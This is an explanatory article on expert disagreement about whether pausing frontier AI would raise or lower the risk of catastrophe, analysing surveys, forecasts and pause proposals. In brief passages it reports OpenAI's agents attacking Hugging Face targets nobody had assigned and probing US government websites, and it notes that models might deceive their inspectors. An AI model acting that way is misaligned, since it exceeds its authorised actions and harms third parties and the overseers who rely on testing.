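# Expert disagreement over whether an AI pause would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe

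## What does it mean to say that a pause raises or lowers the risk?

An AI pause is a halt in training or developing artificial intelligence beyond a stated level, which its proponents intend to be temporary. Most people who want one fear a catastrophe, either because AI systems more capable than people might slip out of human control or because somebody might use them to kill on a vast scale. Some experts who take this danger seriously expect a pause to make catastrophe more likely. The dispute is therefore about whether a pause would reduce the risk at all, as well as by how much and with what drawbacks.

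Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A moratorium is a pause that a law or treaty imposes, often with no fixed end date. A slowdown is continued development at a deliberately reduced pace, and some of the best-known advocates of caution want only this. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

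"Catastrophe" has no settled meaning either. Some researchers ask about human extinction, and others ask about the death of 10% of humanity. Amodei's essay centers on a lesser disaster, in which a swarm of AI agents takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A pause could change the odds of one of these outcomes and barely affect the others, so an estimate means little unless its author says which outcome it covers.

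### From the 2023 letter to the split of 2026

Calls for a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. Its signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. About 30,000 people had signed by that autumn, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading lab stopped.

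That September, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism invited eleven people to debate the question on an online forum, and the writer Scott Alexander summarized the result in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. According to Alexander, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was, whether one could work, or whether it would make things better or worse. The debate is useful evidence that people can disagree about whether a pause would raise or lower the risk without either side dismissing the danger.

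In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated AI research could outrun human control, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for pacing progress, which would make a slowdown possible without committing anyone to it. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, signed but cautioned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

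The same month, OpenAI halted development of its models after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei's September essay cited that incident and AI's growing ability to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. By 2026, Amodei wrote, an extra year or two spent on alignment (the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

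*为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (母, 2026), a Chinese account of the quarrel that followed, lists Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among Amodei's supporters. President Trump called the safety fears a hoax. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wanted companies to move ahead quickly and pause only if they found that they had lost control or a product was unsafe. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that each lab already has enough reason to go at a safe speed, since nobody will want an agent that ignores instructions. The investor Michael Burry suspected self-interest, because a slowdown favors the companies already in front. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) likewise asked whether an industry should police itself when the man proposing the rules runs the leading company.

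Events since then have not fit neatly into that disagreement. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that on September 23 lawmakers led by Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Days later, OpenAI stopped training its latest models after its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, described this as the company's second halt in three months. That same week, Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

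On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first large-scale stage of building it, by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still describes pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on the same day that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) noted that they named no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger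 Mowshowitz (2026) calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported on December 4, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that Congress has three bills before it that would let a new regulator block dangerous models.

### The risk effect

Most of these people talk about danger in general terms. To compare their views one needs a quantity, and the natural one is a difference between two probabilities:

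risk effect = P(catastrophe if someone imposes the pause) − P(catastrophe if nobody does)

A forecaster who puts the risk at 20% without a pause and 15% with one gives a risk effect of minus 5 percentage points, meaning they expect a pause to lower the risk. A forecaster who puts it at 20% without a pause and 24% with one gives plus 4, meaning they expect a pause to raise it. Both give the same risk without a pause, so a survey that collected only that number would miss their disagreement.

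Both probabilities must refer to the same outcome and the same deadline. The deadline matters because a pause that only delayed every later event by two years would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2030 but hardly change the risk by 2100. The cause of the catastrophe matters too. Because AI might prevent other disasters, someone could consistently believe that a pause lowers the chance that AI kills 10% of humanity but raises the chance that a disaster of any kind does.

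People are in sign disagreement when some give a negative risk effect and others a positive one. An average can hide this completely. The average for the two forecasters above is minus half a point, which looks like a shared belief that a pause makes no difference, but neither forecaster believes that.

Sign uncertainty is one person's uncertainty about whether a pause would raise or lower the risk. A forecaster might give 60% weight to an effect of −5 points and 40% to an effect of +4. The weighted average is (0.6 × −5) + (0.4 × 4) = −1.4 points. Again, the average is small even though the forecaster believes a pause would matter a good deal, in one direction or the other. Sutskever's comment seems to express this kind of view, though he gave no numbers.

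### Imposing a pause and observing slow progress

AI progress can be slow because AI is hard to improve, and a pause does not make it harder. How safe the world would be if AI happened to advance slowly is therefore a different question from how a pause would change the risk.

Some invented numbers show the size of the error. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to improve, and the risk of extinction is 5% in the hard case and 35% in the easy one. The overall risk is then 20%. A forecaster who learns that progress has been slow, and infers that AI is hard to improve, will lower their estimate to 5%, a fall of 15 points. Now suppose instead that governments impose a pause, which cuts the risk in the easy case to 30% and leaves the hard case unchanged. The overall risk falls to 17.5%, so the risk effect is minus 2.5 points, a sixth of the fall the forecaster inferred from slow progress.

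The mistake can also make a pause look worse than it is, because pauses tend to follow alarms. Both of OpenAI's halts came after its agents had misbehaved. Suppose that governments pause only when they see something frightening, and that the risk in those cases is 40% without a pause and 30% with one. When nothing frightening happens, the risk is 10%. A forecaster who compares worlds with a pause to worlds without one will find 30% against 10% and conclude that pausing adds 20 points, when it actually removes 10. Statisticians distinguish conditioning on a pause, as this forecaster does, from intervening to cause one, and the effect of a pause on risk is the effect of intervening.

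### Kinds of pause

Even a clean question about intervening needs an intervention. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander sorted the positions in the 2023 debate into five.

The simple pause was the six-month stop by the companies that the letter requested. No debater defended it, and most people thought the labs needed longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway. The surgical pause would start just before dangerous AI arrives, when alignment researchers have the best models to study, and end shortly before less careful rivals could catch up with the leader. If the West were two years ahead of China, it could stop for a little under two years. A single leading lab could do this without anyone else's agreement, but it would have to guess when danger is near and how long its lead is.

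The lead may be short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the November essay in which Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a surgical pause by one company could last a few months at most, and one by all the American companies perhaps a year.

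A regulatory pause lasts until governments have set up an agency, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, to inspect frontier models. David Manheim proposed a version in which the agency would approve small models with little scrutiny and test the largest for abilities such as hacking or copying themselves. Testing fails if a model can deceive its inspectors or is dangerous even during a test. People who expect such failures tend to favor a total stop, which Alexander guessed might gain a few decades before better hardware and methods let anyone train a powerful system on a laptop. The fifth position is no pause.

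Alexander's categories leave out particulars that can decide the sign. The table compares some of his types with actual halts and proposals.

| | Who stops | For how long | What it covers | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | All AI labs | At least six months | Training above GPT-4 | The labs | The calendar |
| Surgical pause | The leading lab or bloc | Less than its lead | The next, dangerous models | The lab, or states | Rivals catching up |
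| Regulatory pause | Companies in participating countries | Until an agency is ready | Frontier models | States, partly through control of chips | The agency opening |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | One company | Open | Training of its latest models | The company | Its confidence in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | One company | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | The company | Its satisfaction with its safety work |
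| Sanders bill, 2026 | Everyone under US law | Permanently | Superintelligence | A new federal department | Repeal |

The first column matters most to people who worry about rivals. A company or country that pauses alone loses some of its lead, but it need not if all the leading developers pause together. Defining what the halt covers is harder than it looks, because a threshold based on GPT-4 would now include models that nobody considers frontier. Enforcement is the least developed part of most proposals. The table has no column for timing, though timing alone changed Amodei's mind between 2023 and 2026 about the value of extra time.

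### The backfire arguments

A backfire argument gives a reason to expect that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose, then at the research group EleutherAI, made most of the arguments listed below, and Alexander and other participants made the rest.

- Computing power and methods pile up during the halt, and developers use them all at once when it ends (the overhang argument).
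- Development moves from those who stop to those who do not, who are probably less careful (displacement).
- Illegal labs inside the pausing countries train models in secret on hardware abroad, with little regard for safety.
- Alignment researchers lose access to stronger models, and may need official permission for their work.
- Companies exploit loopholes in the legal definition of a frontier model, which distorts research in ways that are hard to foresee.
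- Hardware gets cheaper and smaller, so the halt becomes harder to police each year.
- The decision to resume becomes a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research.
- Progress elsewhere forces the pausing countries to resume abruptly.
- Pausing countries threaten or attack those that keep building, or fight among themselves over when to stop pausing.
- A temporary pause hardens into an indefinite one, which then either collapses suddenly or takes ever harsher pressure to maintain, as Matthew Barnett argued.
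- Rules that favor a few large, supposedly safer companies concentrate power in their hands, which was Quintin Pope's concern.
- The world goes without AI that might have protected it from other disasters, such as engineered pathogens.

Each of these arguments depends on the kind of pause. Several don't apply to a mutual pause with good inspection, and the worry that a pause would become permanent hardly applies to a six-week delay at one company.

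Suppose an economist and an engineer both put the risk of extinction at 20%, and an interviewer asks how a pause would change it. The economist pictures every leading developer, American and Chinese, stopping for two years under inspection while researchers study existing models, and answers 15%. The engineer pictures only American companies stopping, for six months and without inspection, and answers 24%. If the interviewer described the engineer's pause to the economist, the economist might well say 24% too, since the two could have identical beliefs about AI and simply be picturing different pauses.

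Something like this happened in 2023. Manheim wrote afterwards that the terms had been misleading and that many opponents had been arguing against something other than what supporters were proposing. Clearer terms would not have ended the argument, though. Manheim also concluded that most of the differences were about predictions rather than values, with those optimistic about alignment opposing a pause. Two people can consider the same fully specified pause and disagree about whether it raises or lowers the risk if one thinks alignment research is already keeping up and the other does not. The one who thinks it is keeping up would see the pause as giving up a lead to gain unnecessary time.

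## What do experts say when asked whether AI development should slow down?

Most surveys about the pace of AI record what experts want, not what they expect a pause to do. An expert may want AI to slow down without having a view on how that would affect risk. The answers still show how many experts want slower progress, how many want faster, and how strongly they feel.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle took this as a sign that concern about the pace of development now extends well beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

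"Slowing or stopping" covers quite different positions. The majority would include Amodei, who wants to pace frontier development but calls a pause undesirable; Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence; and a researcher who wants longer testing before each release but thinks a full stop would let less careful developers take the lead. The figure is good evidence that many researchers want slower development but weak evidence that they want a pause, and it doesn't show how many expect a pause to lower the risk.

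### Speed against safety

A survey of American national security professionals offers a full distribution. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, collected answers from 111 people between April 30 and July 15 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit think tank. Of these, 87% work or have worked for the US government, and the group includes retired generals and former National Security Council directors. One question asked for their view of the trade-off between the speed of AI development and safety, on a five-point scale:

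- strongly prioritize speed: 2%
- lean toward speed: 27%
- balanced: 38%
- lean toward safety: 20%
- strongly prioritize safety: 12%

Strong and leaning responses together total 32% for safety and 29% for speed, a gap of about three people if all 111 answered. Speed leads 27 to 20 among those who only lean one way, so caution's overall lead comes entirely from people with strong views. In the foreword, the institute's chief executive Philip Reiner and the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan describe the balance as "already tilted toward caution". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues later describe the panel as "split rather than settled", which fits the numbers better.

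Only 10% of respondents would give priority to developing systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind a frontier pause would mostly affect. Another 28% preferred general systems with little autonomy, 28% preferred autonomous systems with a narrow purpose, and 22% preferred systems limited in both ways. Respondents were reluctant about highly autonomous general systems but enthusiastic about other kinds of AI, and 78% picked cyber defense as one of the functions that could benefit most.

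They also seem to have little faith in the international coordination that a mutual pause would need. Only 44% had confidence in it as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, the lowest figure for any safeguard on the list, while large majorities trusted testing and technical safeguards. Yet 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, with 10% opposed and 17% uncertain. Someone could support those agreements and still want American companies to train general models as fast as they can.

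In the most widely quoted result, the team asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, 26% set it at 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. The team then compared each respondent's limit with that respondent's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe (more than 10 million deaths) before 2050.

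The headline finding of the Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) is that a majority of national security experts put the risk at or above the limit they thought society should accept. That majority is 34 of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions (61%), or 31% of the full sample. Nine of the 34 put the risk and the limit in the same range, so their estimates may be slightly below their limits. The other 25, or 45% of the 56, clearly thought the risk exceeded the limit, and 22 people thought it fell below.

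Even for those 25, the answer doesn't show whether they think a pause would raise or lower the risk. An official might put the risk at 10%, accept no more than 1%, and still believe that an American halt would raise it to 12% because China would take the lead. Such worries are common in this group, which ranked the loss of American technological superiority to an adversary's AI third among its concerns about military uses of AI.

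### Has opinion among researchers moved?

In summer 2024 a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, 71% of them with doctorates. About four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, 29% said it should, and the rest took neither side (Tech Brew, 2025).

A year earlier, in the fall of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 5% chose much slower, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. Slightly more people chose a faster rate (38%) than a slower one (35%).

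On a scale from −2 for "much slower" to +2 for "much faster", those answers average about +0.15, which is close to the current speed. But only 27% chose the current speed. The average is near the middle because the answers favoring slower and faster development almost cancel out, much as opposite effects on risk do.

| Who answered | When | What the question was about | Slower or more cautious | In between | Faster |
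|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Reported November 2026 | Slowing or stopping frontier development | More than 50% | Under 50% together with "faster" | See left |
| 111 US national security professionals | April to July 2026 | Speed against safety | 32% | 38% | 29% |
| 4,260 AI researchers | Summer 2024 | Whether to develop AI as quickly as possible | About 40% | About 30% | 29% |
| 2,778 AI researchers | Fall 2023 | The rate that would make them most optimistic | 35% | 27% | 38% |

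The share of researchers in the cautious column seems to rise from 35% in 2023 to about 40% in 2024 and more than half in 2026. Some of that rise may be real, since the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's two halts happened between the 2024 and 2026 surveys and probably changed some minds.

The change in wording alone could also produce an apparent rise in caution. A researcher who was happy with the pace of 2023 would have chosen "current speed" that year and been counted in the middle column. The same researcher could reject "as quickly as possible" in the London team's statement and be counted in the cautious column without having changed their mind. If everyone who chose slower progress or the current speed in 2023 had rejected that statement, the cautious share would have been 62%. Compared with that figure, the 40% in 2024 could even mean that caution had declined. Only asking the same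 question repeatedly would show whether caution rose or fell, and none of these teams used another's question.

### Where to put money and effort

Some surveys are about how to allocate resources. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in work on catastrophic risks, gave answers for publication. They rated whether the people working on those risks should put more or less effort into each of several problems, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

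Respondents were most in favor of more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort on this, and the average response was +0.78, compared with −0.14 for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence (AI able to do nearly all human jobs) by 2032 leaned toward more effort on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly toward less.

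The survey's list of fields had no entry for a slowdown or a pause. One respondent wrote in that it deserved its own category and "much more" effort, arguing that a pause would be hard to achieve but that the full-speed alternatives look fragile enough to offset this. The survey didn't ask the other 58 respondents about slowing down, so it gives no percentage for or against. Support for slowing also can't be inferred from the fields that respondents most wanted to expand, which were advocacy, policy and governance, pressure on companies, and relations between China and the United States, because an advocate may be campaigning for a pause or for audits that let development go on.

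Answers about resources are also hard to interpret as opinions about danger. Many of the people whose answers produced the −0.14 work on misaligned AI, so they probably don't think it is harmless. They may think it already gets enough attention compared with other problems. One critic of the results suspected that some people had treated the budget as fixed, so that more for one problem meant less for another, while others had asked for more of nearly everything.

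In 2022 the research organization Rethink Priorities asked people who know the field of AI governance a similar question: how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. It received 107 responses. Respondents' feelings about funding depend on whether they think money would help achieve a goal, as well as on whether they think the goal is good. A respondent might believe that a mutual pause would halve the risk of extinction and still think it a poor use of a grant, because no grant could get the US and China to agree. Another might expect a pause to backfire but support funding research into how one would work, in case a government imposes one anyway.

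### Who chose to answer

All of these figures describe only the people who took part, and some AI experts are more likely to take part than others. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023, which makes the response rate about 14%. Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine-learning researcher, read the questions and declined to take part. Critics quoted in the article objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

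AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses a different complaint, that only a handful of people answered some questions. The group assigned questions to respondents at random, so those who got a given question are an unbiased sample of everyone in the survey. But random assignment cannot make the 2,778 people who took part resemble the roughly 17,000 who did not.

If 35% of the 14% of invited researchers who replied wanted slower progress, they make up about 5% of everyone invited. The true share would be about 5% if everyone who didn't reply wanted progress to continue at its current speed or faster, and about 91% if they all wanted it slower. Both extremes are extremely unlikely, but the survey can't rule them out without an assumption about the researchers who didn't reply.

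If researchers who, like Dietterich, think extinction is far-fetched tend to decline to take part, the sample loses people who think a pause would barely change the risk. The results would then overstate the shares who expect a pause to raise or lower the risk.

The national security sample has the opposite problem, because it probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional contacts and asked participants to suggest others, and 85% of those who answered work on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. Sixteen people answered in interviews, where they may have been more inclined to give answers they thought respectable. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, funded the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies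 expert prediction, helped with the questions, and two of its staff are among the four authors.

In Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili says that the survey closed just before the attack on Hugging Face became public. Speaking for the Institute for Security and Technology, she said she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results, but not in which direction. They would probably have moved respondents toward safety, though an official who concluded that rivals would soon have agents capable of such attacks might have moved toward speed.

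Critics of the safety leaders' survey complained that the organizers had mostly invited people from one school of thought, then presented the result as the view of the field's leaders. They named other groups, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers, who would probably disagree with the result from opposite sides. Another commenter noted that people who think powerful AI is far off are less likely to become safety leaders.

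Petitions have this difficulty in its purest form. Nobody recorded how many employees read *Pacing the Frontier* and refused to sign it, or why.

### From a preference to a sign

Whether someone supports a pause depends on the risk effect and on everything else they think the pause would do. In symbols, a person who weighs the consequences consistently supports a pause when

−R × L + B > 0

where R is the risk effect, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and B is the net value of all the other consequences of the pause, measured in the same units as L. If B is zero, support reveals the sign exactly, because such a person favors a pause only when R is negative. If B is large, support reveals almost nothing about R.

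A doctor might think that a two-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.95%. With eight billion people alive, that would save four million lives on average, so L is 4 million. If the doctor also believes that the pause would delay medical advances that would have saved five million people, then B is −5 million and the total is −1 million. The doctor therefore opposes the pause despite believing that it lowers the risk of extinction. Someone who also counted the generations that extinction would prevent would have a far larger L and might well favor the pause. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked experts what AI could offer humanity, more than half of those who replied mentioned health.

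An expert could also reasonably favor slowing AI development while believing it would raise the risk of extinction. Suppose a political scientist mainly fears that a government will use AI to rule forever, and thinks a slowdown would cut the chance of that from 10% to 5% but raise the risk of extinction from 3% to 3.1% by giving careless rivals time to catch up. Her survey answer would match that of people who expect a slowdown to prevent extinction.

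Reasons like hers, which have little to do with extinction, appear to be common. The London team asked the researchers in its survey an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted thousands of replies by hand. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team reports that the researchers mostly did not worry about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, wanted to learn whether the public debate, which a few powerful voices dominate with extreme promises and threats, represents what researchers think.

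In the same survey, more than three quarters of the researchers who rejected the fastest possible development of AI did not think its risks outnumber its benefits. About 40% of the whole sample rejected that pace and only 9% said the risks outnumber the benefits, so at least 31% did the first without the second. Similarly, 68% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but only 38% wanted faster progress.

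Some survey questions also assume that slower development is safer, for example by using a scale with speed at one end and safety at the other. People who think a pause would backfire reject that assumption. Pentagon officials wrote in their AI strategy of January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who agrees might choose "strongly prioritize speed" out of concern for safety, or "strongly prioritize safety" because they see speed as the way to achieve it, and the results would not show the reasoning behind either answer.

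The AI Impacts question comes closer than the others to whether a slowdown would raise or lower risk, since it asks which speed would be best for humanity's future. It also stipulates that all projects change speed together, which rules out the concern that a slowdown would shift development to other projects. This makes it more striking that 38% wanted faster progress. They might have been thinking of cures and wealth, or of disasters that AI could prevent, but only the second reason implies that a slowdown would raise the risk of catastrophe.

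But the question leaves open whether progress would be slower because governments held AI back or because AI proved hard to improve. Some of the 35% who preferred slower progress may have pictured the second case, and their answer doesn't show whether they think imposing a slowdown would make anyone safer.

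## What do experts say when asked for probabilities?

No published survey or forecasting tournament appears to have asked experts how a pause would change the probability of catastrophe and let them answer in either direction. We therefore don't know how many experts think a pause would lower the risk, raise it or leave it unchanged, or the median and spread of their estimates. Some people have put numbers on particular plans. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI competition, uses two of these numbers as inputs, but both are one group's judgments.

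If asked directly, experts would probably disagree about whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, and individual experts would probably be unsure. The best evidence for this comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts about AI from scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (generalists with strong records in past forecasting tournaments). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. Those forecasts were about AI progress and its effects, though, and the split could be different for opinions about a pause.

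### A single number for the risk

Experts are usually asked only how likely a catastrophe is. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 59 summit attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, that a probability alone is of little use to someone choosing a policy, because it doesn't show whether any given action would change that probability. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how their estimates would differ under different diplomatic or investment choices.

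A single number also mixes together the two probabilities that the risk effect compares. If a forecaster thinks a pause has probability q, and that it is no likelier in dangerous worlds than in safe ones, then

P(catastrophe) = q × P(catastrophe with a pause) + (1 − q) × P(catastrophe without one)

Suppose two summit attendees both put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a pause at 30%. The first expects a risk of 11% with a pause and 31% without one. The second expects 39% with a pause and 19% without one. Weighted by the chance of a pause, both pairs average 25%, but the first attendee thinks a pause would lower the risk by 20 percentage points and the second thinks it would raise the risk by 20.

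Some attendees hinted at what they were assuming. One wrote that "competition between companies and countries means we build superintelligence", which leaves little room for a successful pause. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a public event at Harvard that adapted a question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey and told people to assume that AI development proceeds largely unimpeded. Their answers are roughly estimates of the probability of catastrophe without a pause, but the respondents were a general audience, and the survey had no matching question about a world with a pause.

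A person's baseline also limits how much benefit they can see in a pause. A pause can't remove more risk than there is, so someone who puts the risk at 2% can give a risk effect no lower than −2 points, but could in principle give one as high as +98. This matters because experts' baselines differ so much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent several months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2.13%, and the experts' was 12%.

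If a superforecaster and an expert both thought a pause would halve the risk of catastrophe, the superforecaster would put the effect at about −1 percentage point and the expert at about −6, because they disagree about how high the risk is without a pause. An average of the two would mostly reflect the expert's estimate.

### Slow and rapid progress

The closest thing to a direct survey on this question is the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. Panelists estimated, under two scenarios, the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to people in their work, and a rapid scenario, in which AI can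 match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

The median expert gave much higher probabilities for the rapid scenario. The table also includes the panel's estimates without a scenario, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the medians from the 2022 tournament, which used the same 10% threshold.

| Who forecast, and under what scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
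|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | – |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, 2022, no scenario | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022, no scenario | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The median risk estimate is five times as high under rapid progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Different groups of experts gave the 2022 and 2026 estimates, so the lower figures in 2026 don't show that anyone became less worried.

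In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would become large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

Forecasters who gave the first reason have some grounds to favor a pause if it would buy the same kind of time. Those who expect smaller disasters to bring protective laws have less reason to want a pause before one happens. The panel thought smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

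The panel also forecast the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. With rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15%, against 10% for a catastrophe from AI, which leaves about 5 points for other causes. For the slow scenario, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is a little under 7%, and other causes again account for about 5 points.

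That calculation is crude because it combines medians that may come from different people. Taken at face value, though, it gives little support to the argument that a pause would backfire by leaving the world without AI that could have protected it from other disasters. If the typical expert expected such protection to be large, the risk from other causes should be clearly lower with rapid progress than with slow progress. The experts may have expected some protection but also expected AI to make other disasters worse. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a disaster without it.

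Experts also forecast how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classes two, China and Russia, as authoritarian. When given no scenario, the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies in the group would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that the total would reach five or more. Forecasters who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

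So someone who mainly fears permanent dictatorship could also cite this panel in favor of slower progress. But the panel forecast the effects of AI's speed, not of a forced halt, and a government enforcing a halt might need some of the surveillance tools a dictatorship would use.

### From slow progress to a pause

The table lists a 10% risk by 2100 if AI races ahead and a 2% risk if it doesn't. The 8-point difference is not a sound estimate of how much a pause would lower the risk, for several reasons, beginning with the baseline.

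AI progress may not be rapid even without a pause. When the experts weren't asked to assume a scenario, their median risk by 2050 was 2%, much closer to the 1% for slow progress than the 5% for rapid progress. If slow and rapid were the only possibilities, an expert with these medians would have to give rapid progress a probability of about 25%, since (0.75 × 1%) + (0.25 × 5%) = 2%. The 2030 figures imply about 24%. This is only a rough guide, because the panel's scenarios also include a moderate one and medians can't generally be averaged this way. But even if a pause guaranteed slow progress, it would lower this expert's risk by 2050 by 1 percentage point, not the 4 points that separate the rapid and slow scenarios.

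Rapid progress may be more likely than that. In the panel's eighth wave, which closed on May 11, participants forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the testing organization METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the experts underestimate the speed of AI progress generally, they also underestimate the risk without a pause, and a pause could reduce risk by more than they think.

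The slow scenario describes what AI can do but not why it can't do more, so forecasters have to imagine the reason. Many would assume that AI had turned out to be hard to improve and lower their risk estimates accordingly. That reduction wouldn't apply to an imposed pause, which doesn't make AI harder to improve.

If AI progress is slow because AI is hard to improve, it is slow for everyone, including secret labs and governments that would never sign a treaty. That kind of slowdown needs no inspectors and gives no country reason to suspect another of cheating. A pause slows only those who obey it, and it can create conflict over those who don't. The panel's slow scenario is therefore much closer to a mutual pause with perfect compliance than to a unilateral one.

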